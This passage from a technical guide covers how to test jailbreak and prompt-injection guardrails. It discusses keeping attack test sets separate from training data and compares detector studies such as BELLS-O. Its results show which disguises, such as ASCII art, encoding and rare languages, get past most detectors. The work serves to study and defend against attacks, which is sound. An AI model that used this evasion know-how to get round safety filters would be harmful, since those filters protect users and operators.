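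The perfect score is also weak evidence of memorisation. The private benchmark has only 50 items, and a detector with a true error rate of nearly 6% would have a 5% chance of getting them all right. A language model wrote the items for the GuardNet project, so ProtectAI's detector is unlikely to have trained on those exact texts. Neves and colleagues point out that the language model may have reproduced well-known attack patterns, which would make the items familiar in form. But such a detector is meant to recognise well-known injection patterns, and it can do that well without having memorised the items.

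Neves and colleagues also mistakenly present the zero as the highest F1 over all thresholds. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, a threshold low enough to flag everything gives a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, so the highest F1 must be at least 0.667. The zero must therefore come from a fixed threshold. GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 uses a threshold chosen on the JailbreakBench items themselves. It is only slightly better than flagging everything, and GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless prompts to reach it. GuardNet ranks these requests better than ProtectAI's detector, with an AUROC of 0.747 compared with 0.600, but neither separates harmful from harmless requests well.

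GuardNet's development history is more informative about new attacks. The first version had an F1 of 0.46 on data it hadn't trained on. Adding datasets with other languages and attack techniques raised this to 0.87 without changing the design. When the developers later had to drop datasets because of their licences, F1 fell by about 0.16, and training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. The tests were exploratory, and some of the gain may come from added datasets that resemble the test data. Still, the results suggest that a detector can miss attacks simply because its training data contains nothing similar, even when the test isn't contaminated.

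### One average, two detection rates

A single detection rate hides this problem when a test mixes familiar attacks with new ones. In an invented example, guardrail A catches 98% of attacks that resemble its training data and 50% of those that don't, while guardrail B catches 80% and 75%. Weighting each rate by its share of the attacks, as for any other groups in a test set, gives:

| Guardrail | Familiar attacks | New attacks | Overall, 60% familiar | Overall, 10% familiar |
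|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% | about 79% | about 55% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 78% | about 76% |

A looks slightly better than B on a test set where 60% of the attacks are familiar. But if only 10% of the attacks on the live service are familiar, A misses 45% of all attacks there and B misses about 24%. An operator can only guess in advance what share of attacks will be familiar, so it is safer to plan with the detection rate on new attacks.

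## How can test attacks be kept separate from training data?

To measure how well a guardrail detects new attacks, a tester needs attacks that were not in its training data, even in altered form. Developers who train their own guardrail can ensure this when they split their data into training and test sets, but anyone testing a finished product can only look for overlap afterwards, often without access to the training data.

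### Why a random split isn't enough

The simplest way to divide a collection is to assign 80% of the items to training and 20% to testing at random. Suppose the collection contains three versions of one attack, and one of them lands in the test set. Each of the other two has a 20% chance of landing there as well, so the chance that both do is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the guardrail trains on at least one near-copy of the test attack. For an attack with *k* near-copies:

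Chance of at least one near-copy in training = 1 − 0.2ᵏ

If a test attack has even one near-copy, a random split that uses 80% of the items for training has an 80% chance of putting that copy in the training data. Five-fold cross-validation has the same problem because it also trains on 80% of the items each time. Keeping all versions of an attack on the same side of the split prevents this.

### Building the groups

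1. Record each item's dataset, date, author and conversation and, for a generated attack, its template and underlying request.
2. Make a normalised copy of each text for comparison, with lower-case letters, single spaces and no invisible characters.
3. Remove exact copies of the normalised texts.
4. Find near-copies by the words or characters they share.
5. Find paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
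6. Put items in the same group if they are near-copies or paraphrases, or if they share a template, request, author or conversation.
7. Assign whole groups to training or test, with a similar share of attacks on each side.
8. Search the finished training set once more for every test item.

The guardrail should still receive the original text, since unusual characters may be part of the attack. Exact copies can also reveal labelling errors. Goehausen and Sousa look for prompts that occur in several datasets with conflicting labels and relabel them by hand. But a sample of production traffic used to estimate the FPR should keep its copies, because a guardrail that flags a harmless message sent by 500 customers raises 500 false alarms.

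For step 4, a program divides each text into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a few words or characters. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles they share divided by the total number of distinct shingles in both. "Please tell me the monthly fee for this card" has seven three-word shingles. Changing "monthly" to "annual" changes three of them, so the two sentences share four of ten distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.4. With five-character shingles, the similarity is 0.58. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word message gives a similarity of about 0.94 with three-word shingles. With a single cut-off, the program therefore misses more near-copies among short messages than among long ones.

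Jaccard similarity also works badly for an attack inside a longer document. If a 1,000-word document contains a 50-word injection word for word, the similarity between the two is only about 0.05. Containment, the share of the shorter text's shingles that also occur in the longer one, is 1.

### Choosing a cut-off

Biswas, like Goehausen and Sousa, counts texts as near-copies at a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8. Biswas found no near-copies between datasets, but 4.4% of the items in one of them, deepset, had a near-copy within the same dataset. A random split of deepset would therefore put near-copies of a few test items in the training data. Shire and Kim compared texts by how often short character sequences occur in them. In two of their stress sets, they removed any item whose cosine similarity to a training item reached 0.90, where 1 means the sequences occur in the same proportions.

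A cut-off that is too low removes useful data. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe this problem in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, their paper on building a small guardrail for Russian and English. They first compared training candidates with their test sets by four-character sequences. This removed 92% to 96% of the candidates, probably because unrelated texts in the same language share many such short sequences. They then switched to three-word shingles and, in some stages, dropped any candidate with more than 50% overlap.

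A strict rule against near-copies removed many harmless Russian examples that the team had paired with harmful ones on the same topic. A guardrail needs such pairs to learn the difference, so in the stage that supplied most of the training set, the team removed only exact copies of at least 40 characters and flagged near-copies for review. As a result of this looser rule, 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, one of the test sets, still overlapped with the training data after training.

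When a tester groups similar items instead of deleting them, a low similarity cut-off can join most of a collection into a single group that can't be divided between training and test data. This happens because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong in one group, even if A doesn't resemble C.

The right cut-off for embeddings is harder to state because it depends on the embedding model. In Fomin's benchmark, the average similarity was 0.635 between texts from the same dataset and 0.545 between texts from different datasets. A cut-off near these averages would link many texts that share only a style. A tester can read a sample of pairs at several similarity levels and pick the level above which most pairs make the same request. Embeddings may also place an attack close to a harmless question about it, so using them for grouping is safer than using them for automatic deletion.

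A search for copies should be tested to confirm that it can find them. Oblakov and colleagues did this by adding test items to the data they searched. Complete copies had a containment of 1, and copies with 20% of the text cut off still had at least 0.70. This test doesn't cover paraphrases, translations or encoded text, which Goehausen and Sousa say their own method would miss.

### When templates and requests overlap

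Grouping by both template and request can fail if a program has combined every request with every template. In an invented collection of 50 requests and 20 templates, each of the 1,000 attacks shares a template or a request with many others, and the links join all of them into one group. The tester can set aside some requests and some templates instead:

| | 40 requests used in training | 10 requests kept for testing |
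|---|---|---|
| **16 templates used in training** | 640 attacks, all for training | 160 attacks with a new request |
| **4 templates kept for testing** | 160 attacks with a new template | 40 attacks with both new |

Only 40 attacks are new in both respects, so the clean test is small. The two cells of 160 can't go into the training set, but they are still useful for testing because they can show whether the guardrail has more trouble with new requests or with new templates.

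Goehausen and Sousa used a simpler grouping, which keeps near-copies and parts of the same long prompt together. They trained and tested the same model with a random split and with a grouped one, and used the difference in F1 to estimate how much near-copies raise the score on the random split. In an earlier version, the grouped split didn't balance attacks and harmless items, so part of the difference came from the uneven mix. The headline scores for their detector, Gate, still come from the random split.

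Another of their checks can't detect leakage. They compared Gate's existing predictions with randomly shuffled labels, found an AUC of 0.515, and took this as confirmation that there was no leakage. But a detector that had memorised every test item would also have an AUC of about 0.5 on this check, because random labels are unrelated to any detector's predictions.

### What each split measures

| Split | What is new in the test | What may still be familiar |
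|---|---|---|
| Random rows | The individual item | Near-copies, templates, authors, dataset style |
| Grouped rows | The template, request, author or conversation | Dataset style, type of attack |
| Unseen attack family | The technique, such as role-play | Dataset style, if the same datasets supply both sides |
| Unseen dataset | The source, with its format and labelling policy | Techniques and templates that other datasets also contain |
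| Attacks recorded after the training cut-off | The date of the record | Old attacks that people still use |

Grouping related prompts before splitting the data keeps near-copies of training prompts out of the test set, but the two sets can still share a style. Shire and Kim kept every paraphrase and disguised version of a prompt on the same side of the split. Their DeBERTa detector still had a higher F1 on the 934 test items derived from templates (0.997) than on the 2,984 from outside sources (0.983). The same language model had helped to write template items for both training and testing, so the detector could have learned that model's phrasing. The template items may also be easier to classify.

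Holding out a family of attacks has a similar weakness. Fomin notes that the developers of TaskTracker, an earlier detector that reads activations, left some types of attack out of training but took the training and test data from the same datasets. Suppose every injection in a dataset sits in an email with the same unusual layout, while the harmless emails come from elsewhere. A detector trained on injections that ask for private data could then catch held-out injections that ask for a translation by recognising the layout. Its detection rate would wrongly suggest that it handles new types of attack. Adding harmless emails with the same layout to the test would expose the problem, because the detector would flag those too.

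Fomin avoids this problem by leaving every dataset in a category out of training at once. Average accuracy was 2.6 points lower than when one dataset was left out at a time. But accuracy on the emails in LLMail-Inject rose by 9.9 points when the other indirect injection datasets were also left out, which Fomin attributes to confusing signals in those datasets.

A small difference between training and test attacks can matter more than whether they belong to the same family. One disguise in Oblakov and colleagues' tests imitates Russian typed with the wrong keyboard layout. An earlier version of the guardrail had trained on this disguise, but with different substitutions for a few letters, and it missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in the test. After the team made the substitutions match and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. The substitutions weren't the only change, so the comparison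 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from matching them. The lower figure is also a poor guide to how the guardrail will handle a slightly different disguise, because it trained on the one being tested. Shire and Kim similarly write that their disguised attacks use methods already present in training, and so test only known disguises.

### When a time split fails

Splitting the data by date resembles real deployment, where a guardrail must handle attacks sent after its training ended. Biswas cites earlier work which found that deployed filters missed a growing share of attacks over months as the attacks changed.

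The date on a record shows when somebody sent the attack, not when it was invented. People reuse well-known jailbreaks for years, so a log from after the cut-off can consist mostly of old attacks. The detection rate on such a log is a reasonable forecast of next month's rate if the mix of attacks stays the same, but it can greatly overstate how well the guardrail detects new attacks.

A tester can separate old attacks from new ones by searching older collections for each attack and dating its template by the earliest match. Finding no match doesn't prove that an attack is new, because it may have circulated in private or in another language.

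Many guardrails also have two cut-off dates, one for the data their developers used for fine-tuning and one for the text that somebody else used to train the underlying language model. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that this text includes public injection datasets such as deepset and BIPIA. An attack can therefore be more recent than the fine-tuning data and still have appeared in the underlying model's training text.

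### A worked audit

Oblakov and colleagues searched for overlap again after they had trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro, this time comparing 736,803 texts from the training data with almost all the test sets they scored. They found notable overlap in four:

| Test set | Items that overlap with training | Result after removing overlapping items |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | At least 27.1% | Detection rate of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
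| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 stays at 0.823 without exact copies, and falls to 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Detection rate falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by 0.017 |

In S-Eval, a public set of attacks, only one category of jailbreak overlapped with the training data, which contains its templates word for word. The guardrail caught 99.6% of the attacks in this category. The team removed the whole category, about 1,000 prompts, and the guardrail caught 78.4% of the remaining 9,000.

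A category with a tenth of the prompts can't change the average by much more than 2.2 points, even with perfect detection, so a fall of that size isn't reassuring. The gap between 99.6% and 78.4% is more informative. It may come partly from familiar templates and partly from an easy type of attack. Testing the same requests in templates that the guardrail hasn't seen would help separate the two effects.

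The guardrail missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian injections, so removing the items that overlap with the training data can't noticeably change its detection rate of 0.999. Oblakov and colleagues therefore don't treat this rate as an independent estimate of how well the guardrail generalises. They had used the public source of this test set as training data, and had also turned some of its items into disguised training examples, which their search for overlaps can't match with the originals.

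The search has the same problem with translations. It found only 0.07% overlap for an English version of the same 4,417 attacks. The guardrail caught 88% of the attacks in English, 12 points less than in Russian. This gap alone isn't good evidence that the guardrail memorised the Russian texts, because Qwen3Guard's smallest version also did better in Russian, by about 16 points.

Overlap with training data doesn't always raise a score. In Aegis-2.0, removing 199 exact copies left F1 unchanged to three decimal places, which suggests that the guardrail did no better on those prompts than on the others. Reporting only the overlap, and not the new score, would have made this test look less reliable than it probably is.

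The team also set aside 156 Russian dialogues before development and scored the finished guardrail on them once. Results on three other internal test sets had influenced which versions the team kept, and the team didn't record how often it had checked each set. Choosing between versions this way can inflate a result even if no test item is in the training data.

The guardrail caught 142 of the 156 attacks in the reserved set (91%). It also flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% in two of the sets used during development. Many of these replies continue a role-play that the attack began, which Oblakov and colleagues think may explain the difference. An operator with only the development results would have badly underestimated the false alarms on such replies.

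The final search for overlap did not include the reserved set, so the amount of overlap remaining there is unknown. The reserved set had gone through the same removal procedure as Aegis-2.0, where 21.3% of the prompts still overlapped.

### When the training data is secret

Oblakov and colleagues rescored only their own guardrail without the overlapping items, so their audit doesn't correct the scores of the 34 others they tested. A tester can search another guardrail's training data for overlap only if the developers have published that data. Otherwise, the tester must rely on indirect evidence.

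If a guardrail's developers published fixed weights, its training data can't contain an attack written after the release date, though it can contain the template that the attack uses. The release date is weaker evidence for a guardrail that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer may update the guardrail without changing its name. The tester should record the guardrail's version and the date of each test.

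Developers' disclosures can reveal that a test set is contaminated but can seldom rule it out. One of Nvidia's Nemotron guard models has training data that derives partly from Aegis-2.0 and overlaps with the Aegis-2.0 test set, so Oblakov and colleagues flagged the model's scores on that set. When developers list their training datasets, they usually don't specify which items they used or which public attacks they rewrote for training. For example, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data has 19,551 source tags, but the published description names only representative sources.

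Keeping a test set private stops developers from downloading it. However, a tester who sends the items to a hosted guardrail reveals them to its developer, who may store them and train on them. A private set can also overlap with training data if its compilers copied jailbreaks from a forum, because other developers may have copied the same ones.

Writing new attacks is the surest way to avoid copies of training data, but the new attacks may differ from public ones in difficulty, as Young's new prompts did. Writers can reduce this problem by matching each new attack to a similar public one and writing a harmless counterpart to each. Writers who know the public attacks well may still reproduce their patterns.

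Paraphrasing public attacks takes less work than writing new ones. If a guardrail catches an original but misses a faithful paraphrase, it may have memorised the original. The rewriting may also have made the attack less explicit, so someone has to check that each paraphrase still makes the same request. Good detection on paraphrases doesn't prove that the guardrail can handle new attacks, since the request and the overall plan haven't changed. Language models also leave their own phrasing in the texts they rewrite, and the guardrail may have been trained on that phrasing.

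### Private or public test sets

A private test set can stay new to developers for years, but outsiders have to trust the people who run it. Oblakov and colleagues published HiveTraceGuard-Pro's weights but not its training data, internal test sets or evaluation code. Other researchers can run the guardrail on their own attacks but can't repeat the search for overlap or examine the 71 harmless replies in the reserved set.

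Anyone can check the labels in a public set such as PIDS-Bench, search it for copies or run another guardrail on it. These checks are useful because published counts can include repeated items. PIDS-Bench has 43,172 test and training instances but only 40,479 different prompts, since Shire and Kim built two of the stress sets mainly from prompts in the main test set. They report this, and anyone with the files can confirm it. But developers can now train on all of these prompts, so the benchmark will probably become less useful as a test of new attacks with each generation of guardrails.

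A reasonable compromise is to keep the current test set private and publish it when a new one replaces it. The compilers can release a digital fingerprint of the private file at the start, as Shire and Kim did for their public files. Testers should run a few unchanged guardrails on both the old set and the new one. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a lower detection rate means a weaker guardrail or a harder test.

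A public test set is better for settling a disagreement about labels or scoring, while a private or newly written one is better for a purchasing decision that depends on how well a guardrail handles new attacks.

### A reporting template

The following template is filled in with HiveTraceGuard-Pro's results on S-Eval:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Data sources | S-Eval attacks, with no harmless items |
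| Overlap found | 10.0%, all in one category; the search can't find translations or disguised copies |
| Split rule | Overlapping category separated after training |
| Threshold source | Fixed at 0.5 for all test sets and both languages |
| Detection rate on familiar attacks | 99.6% of about 1,000 |
| Detection rate on other attacks | 78.4% of 9,000 |
| FPR at the same threshold | Needs a separate set of harmless items |

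The second detection rate is labelled "other" attacks because the search found no overlap with the training data but couldn't rule it out. Testers who have grouped the data or written new attacks can state in that row exactly what was new, such as the template, the request or the source.

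## What do independent comparisons of guardrails find?

Many published scores come from a guardrail's own developers, who also choose the test data and the competing guardrails. In an independent comparison, people with no guardrail to sell test many guardrails on the same data. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez published an early one in 2024, GuardBench, which combines 40 safety datasets. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) note in *BELLS-O* that GuardBench predates the current guardrails and reports neither cost nor speed. According to Mariaccia and colleagues, GuardBench also covered mainly IBM's Granite models, Llama Guard and a few related models, so it did not show how well commercial detectors perform.

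### The BELLS study of 2025

Mariaccia and colleagues tested five such detectors in early 2025: Lakera Guard, ProtectAI's LLM Guard, Nvidia's NeMo, WhyLabs' LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. They compared them with six general language models, which received only a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. The ranking uses a combined score:

BELLS score = ¼ × detection of disguised requests + ¼ × detection of plain requests + ½ × (1 − FPR)

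The FPR comes from 330 plain harmless prompts. A guardrail that flags everything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing. The table gives eight of the eleven systems, with the swapped detection columns corrected:

| System | Detection, disguised | Detection, plain | FPR | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
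| DeepSeek V3 | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models ranked above all five detectors. Even the best detector, NeMo, sends the prompt to a general model, GPT-3.5, with longer instructions. Mariaccia and colleagues call this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, meaning a model's general abilities matter more than specialised training or hand-written rules.

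The size of the lead depends on the plain requests, which some of these detectors weren't designed to catch. If the score gave half its weight to disguised requests and half to the FPR, LLM Guard would score 0.90 and rank fourth, just behind Grok 2. DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large would fall below Lakera Guard and NeMo. That score would overrate LLM Guard, though, because an FPR measured on plain prompts doesn't count false alarms on disguised harmless ones.

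In a separate test, the general models' responses to prompts also often contradicted their own classifications of those prompts. This happened on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. These contradictions were mostly presented as cases where a model answered a request that it classified as harmful, but the published chart also counts requests that it refused and classified as harmless. Using a second call to the same model to classify requests could therefore stop some harmful ones that it would otherwise answer.

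### How BELLS-O was built

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Hadrien Mariaccia worked on both studies, so the second is not a rival group's attack on the first. The team built four datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,400 (100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, 300 harmless) | Harmful items mostly 30% handwritten, 40% from public sets, 30% generated |
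| Replies | 1,300 pairs of a request and a reply | Replies generated by an uncensored model |
| In-house jailbreaks | 6,406 prompts made from 720 requests | 13 techniques, such as encoding, rare languages and role-play |
| BET jailbreaks | 9,069 prompts made from 11 requests | 843 combinations of disguises from BET, an existing attack tool |

The team checked requests more strictly than replies. Two researchers approved every request, while one of them read 200 of the 1,000 harmful replies. The team confirmed all 300 harmless replies by hand. Nobody outside the team labelled a sample, so there is no independent measure of how clear the labels are.

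The first version of the request set favoured Ministral 3B, one of the systems tested and a small model from the company Mistral. It detected about 97% of the harmful requests, some of which another Mistral model had generated. After the team paraphrased the 380 generated requests, Ministral's rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates changed little. If the whole drop came from those 380 requests, the generator's style had given Ministral a large advantage on them, about 9 percentage points.

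Waibl and colleagues added four public datasets, two of jailbreaks and two of prompt injections. They ran each specialised guardrail only on its main task, which removed the disadvantage that jailbreak detectors had in the 2025 ranking. The exception was Lakera Guard, which covers both content moderation and attacks.

### Content moderation

On plain requests, the best guard models did as well as the best general models. The table shows a selection of the 24 systems tested on the request set:

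| System | Kind | Detection | FPR | Seconds per request | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict mode | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.029 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
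| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The differences in detection between the first three systems are not statistically significant. On replies, two guard models and three general models all scored between 94.3% and 96.1%.

This reverses the 2025 result for content moderation, probably because the newer study included better guard models. The 2025 study did not include Granite or Qwen3Guard. Both studies tested Llama Guard 4, which caught about 63% of the plain harmful requests in 2025, averaged over the harm categories, and 70.4% in BELLS-O, well behind the leaders both times. Results also vary so much among specialised guardrails that being specialised is a poor guide to quality.

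Qwen3Guard's first place depends on its mode. In loose mode it would detect 82.3% of the harmful requests and rank about 16th. Counting "controversial" content as harmful causes no false positives here because Waibl and colleagues left borderline requests out of the test. The 300 harmless requests are everyday ones, so the FPR of zero doesn't show how the guardrail would treat harmless requests that are harder to classify.

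### Speed and cost

Speed is the main practical reason to choose a specialised guardrail for content moderation. The median specialised system was about five times as fast as the median general model. Part of that gap comes from the test setup, because Waibl and colleagues timed local guardrails without network delays but timed hosted systems over the internet from one American server. Among hosted systems, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast.

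Cost depends heavily on how an operator runs the model. The table's price for Qwen3Guard assumes a rented processor that handles one request at a time, while the provider of gpt-oss-120b shares its hardware among many customers. This makes gpt-oss-120b look half as expensive, even though it is much larger. When the researchers ran Qwen3Guard on a cheaper processor with 512 requests at once, its cost fell from 12.9 cents to 0.4 cents per 1,000 requests.

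Batching lowers the cost but makes users wait. At about 10 milliseconds per request, a batch of 512 takes around 5 seconds, and each request waits for the whole batch. Batching therefore suits operators who review logs overnight better than those who must block a message before the model answers. A service with little traffic may never fill a batch, and it also pays for its processor's idle hours.

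The prices of general models differ widely too. On the jailbreak and injection sets, GPT-5.2 cost $1.05 per 1,000 prompts and Grok 4.1 Fast cost $0.10. At a million similar messages a day, GPT-5.2 would cost about $1,050 a day and Grok about $97. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks and Grok caught 84.6%, with similar FPRs, so whether the extra detection is worth the money depends on how much harm a missed attack can do.

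### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

General models still outperformed dedicated detectors on jailbreaks, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in a jailbreak template as harmless, whereas the 2025 score ignored such prompts. The median false positive rate on these prompts was 50.4% for the five dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. A detector that flags every jailbreak template scores badly under this labelling, even if its developers intended it to work that way.

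The results for single datasets show how much a score depends on the test:

| System | In-house: detection | In-house: FPR | WildJailbreak: detection | WildJailbreak: FPR | Forum jailbreaks: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 85.7% | 53.6% | 99.0% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 98.7% | 32.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 4.4% | 96.7% | 31.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 11.5% | 86.4% | 20.5% | 82.5% |

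Lakera Guard's detection rate is 13 points higher on WildJailbreak than on the in-house set, but it distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts less well there. It flagged 99.0% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a rate a vendor could truthfully advertise, but it also flagged 96.2% of the harmless ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a prompt was harmful. On the in-house set, the gap between the two rates was 32 points.

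The general models had the higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets. Dedicated detectors did better on the fourth, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared on forums and elsewhere, with a median of 91.8% against 73.1% for general models. This exception matters because the set is the only one of the four made of attacks that people wrote for real use. But the prompts have been public for years, and the detectors may have been trained on them. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of them but only about 18% of the in-house jailbreaks. The researchers couldn't calculate an FPR for the forum set because nobody had verified that its other prompts were harmless.

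Averages also hide attack techniques that hardly any system detects. When requests in the in-house set were written in ASCII art (letters made out of punctuation marks), 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful prompts. The other two, LLM Guard and PIGuard, had apparently learned to react to the format, since LLM Guard flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless, and PIGuard flagged 90% of the harmful ones and 88% of the harmless ones.

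Newer or larger general models did not reliably catch more attacks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models. The newer or larger model had the lower FPR in five pairs, but in three of those five it also detected fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 had a lower average FPR than GPT-5.2 (12.5% versus 15.9%) but caught fewer jailbreaks (86.4% versus 90.5%). This weakens the "bitter lesson", which suggests that more capable models should detect more attacks.

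Two dedicated detectors performed best on prompt injections. PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false positive rate of 14.4%. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2%. However, the general models were instructed to judge whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. An injection that tells a model to ignore its task and write a poem isn't harmful in the ordinary sense, so "benign" could be a reasonable answer.

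PIGuard's result is also a poor predictor of its performance in agents. In Liu's test on the outputs of agents' tools, it caught only 2.1% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%. The injection sets in BELLS-O have been public since 2023 and 2024, so PIGuard may have been trained on some of their contents. Tool outputs also differ in format from typed prompts.

### What the sample sizes hide

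The 6,406 in-house jailbreaks come from only 720 requests, so they are not independent. Waibl and colleagues widened their confidence intervals to allow for this, which made GPT-5.2's interval about one and a half times as wide as it would be for independent prompts. The interval doesn't account for the choice of attack techniques, though, and GPT-5.2's detection rate ranged from 11.6% on ASCII art to 96.5% on requests hidden in structured text such as JSON. A different mix of techniques could change its average detection rate by far more than the 1.4-point margin of error.

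The BET set is much less informative than its size suggests. Its 8,233 harmful prompts are disguised versions of ten requests and, by the researchers' estimate of the clustering, provide only about as much information as 155 independent prompts. Its 836 harmless prompts are all disguised versions of a single sentence. Without them, the average FPR of the smaller Prompt Guard 2 would fall from 26.3% to 14.3%, so the finding that every dedicated detector exceeds 25% depends partly on these prompts.

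Waibl and colleagues also left out attacks that a program optimises against a particular model. They argue that a guardrail should block anything dangerous, whether or not it works on one target, and that optimised prompts are tied to the model used to find them. Leaving these attacks out keeps the test equally relevant to every target model, but the suffixes in the in-house set only imitate the look of optimised ones. The study doesn't cover multi-turn conversations, agents or live traffic. The team ran the jailbreak tests once and repeated the content-moderation tests five times.

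### Attacks that pass the guardrail and attacks that succeed

The *SoK* survey by Wang and colleagues includes the optimised attacks that BELLS-O omits. It uses the two measures introduced earlier to compare 13 guardrail configurations protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The averages over nine attack methods include:

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks that pass the guardrail | Attacks that succeed |
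|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Reply | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GradientCuff | Model's internal gradients | 26.9% | 14.8% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama Guard | Reply | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Prompt Guard let through more than twice as many attacks as Llama Guard, yet fewer attacks succeeded when it was in use. It missed nearly all attacks of several kinds, but Llama-3 refused many of those. It blocked every prompt from LLM-Fuzzer, a program that varies jailbreak templates written by people. Those prompts succeeded 49% of the time with no guardrail and 39% with Llama Guard. LLM-Fuzzer accounts for about 70% of the difference in success rates between the two guardrails.

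Part of this contrast comes from comparing a guardrail on prompts with one on replies. But two guardrails' ranking can also depend on the measure used when both try to recognise the attack itself. GradientCuff let through fewer attacks than WildGuard did on prompts (26.9% against 35.2%), but slightly more attacks succeeded against it (14.8% against 14.3%). The second difference could be due to chance.

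Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by the average of five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: both attack rates, added delay, memory use and FPR. Prompt Guard ranks first, and GuardReasoner applied to prompts ranks last despite having the lowest attack success rate. The Perplexity Filter, which let through 95.8% of attacks, ranks above both versions of GuardReasoner.

Delay and memory make up two fifths of this composite score. Without them, GuardReasoner on replies would move from 11th place to first. Either ranking can be right, depending on how much memory an operator has to spare, but a single composite uses the same weights for every operator. Waibl and colleagues therefore keep detection, false alarms, speed and cost separate.

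### What makes a comparison fair

Each guardrail should receive input in the format its developers intended, because pasting the same bare text into every guardrail could put some at a disadvantage. A guard model may need a particular template, a separate field for the reply, or the user's request alongside a tool result. Waibl and colleagues use each guard model's own format. When testing replies, they score the model's verdict on the reply, even if it also gives one on the request.

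Guardrails should also be compared at the same FPR. BELLS-O ranks Lakera Guard first in jailbreak detection, at 95.3%, but Lakera Guard's average FPR was 81.9%. Flagging 82% of all prompts at random would detect 82% of the attacks, only 13 points fewer. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% at an FPR of 15.9%, about 75 points more than random flagging at that rate. Many guard models and hosted judges return only a verdict, so testers can't adjust a threshold to match their FPRs. Testers then have to report both rates and shouldn't rank by detection alone.

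For a general model, the instructions are part of the guardrail. Waibl and colleagues tried three on the request set: a one-line question, a longer description of the moderator's job, and the same description with the list of harm categories. Accuracy changed in different directions:

| Model | One-line question | Longer description | Description with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
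| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The researchers used the one-line question for every model because it doesn't steer a model towards their categories. But the same wording didn't suit every model equally. It suited GPT-5.2 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by ten points, so Claude's low place in the content-moderation ranking is partly due to the question. Choosing the best instructions for each model would be fairer, provided the tester chose them using separate data. Otherwise the general models would benefit from instructions tuned on the test set.

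Fomin found a much larger effect on indirect prompt injections. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the detection rate from 11% to 93%, while the FPR rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. If a paper reported only the detection rate, the judge would look useless with the first instructions and excellent with the second. But if one message in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct with either set. A published result for a "general model as judge" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact instructions and the FPR.

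A vendor that runs a comparison can influence the choice of test data, settings and input format. Guardrails AI, which sells guardrails, published an index of 24 of them in 2025, and Waibl and colleagues point out that its own products lead most of the categories. Those products may be good and the tests honest. But a vendor knows the best settings and input format for its own guardrail better than for its rivals', and it can unintentionally pick test data that resembles its training data. Outsiders can check for these problems if the vendor publishes the test items, each system's settings and the individual verdicts.

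## What can recorded attacks not show about a live attacker?

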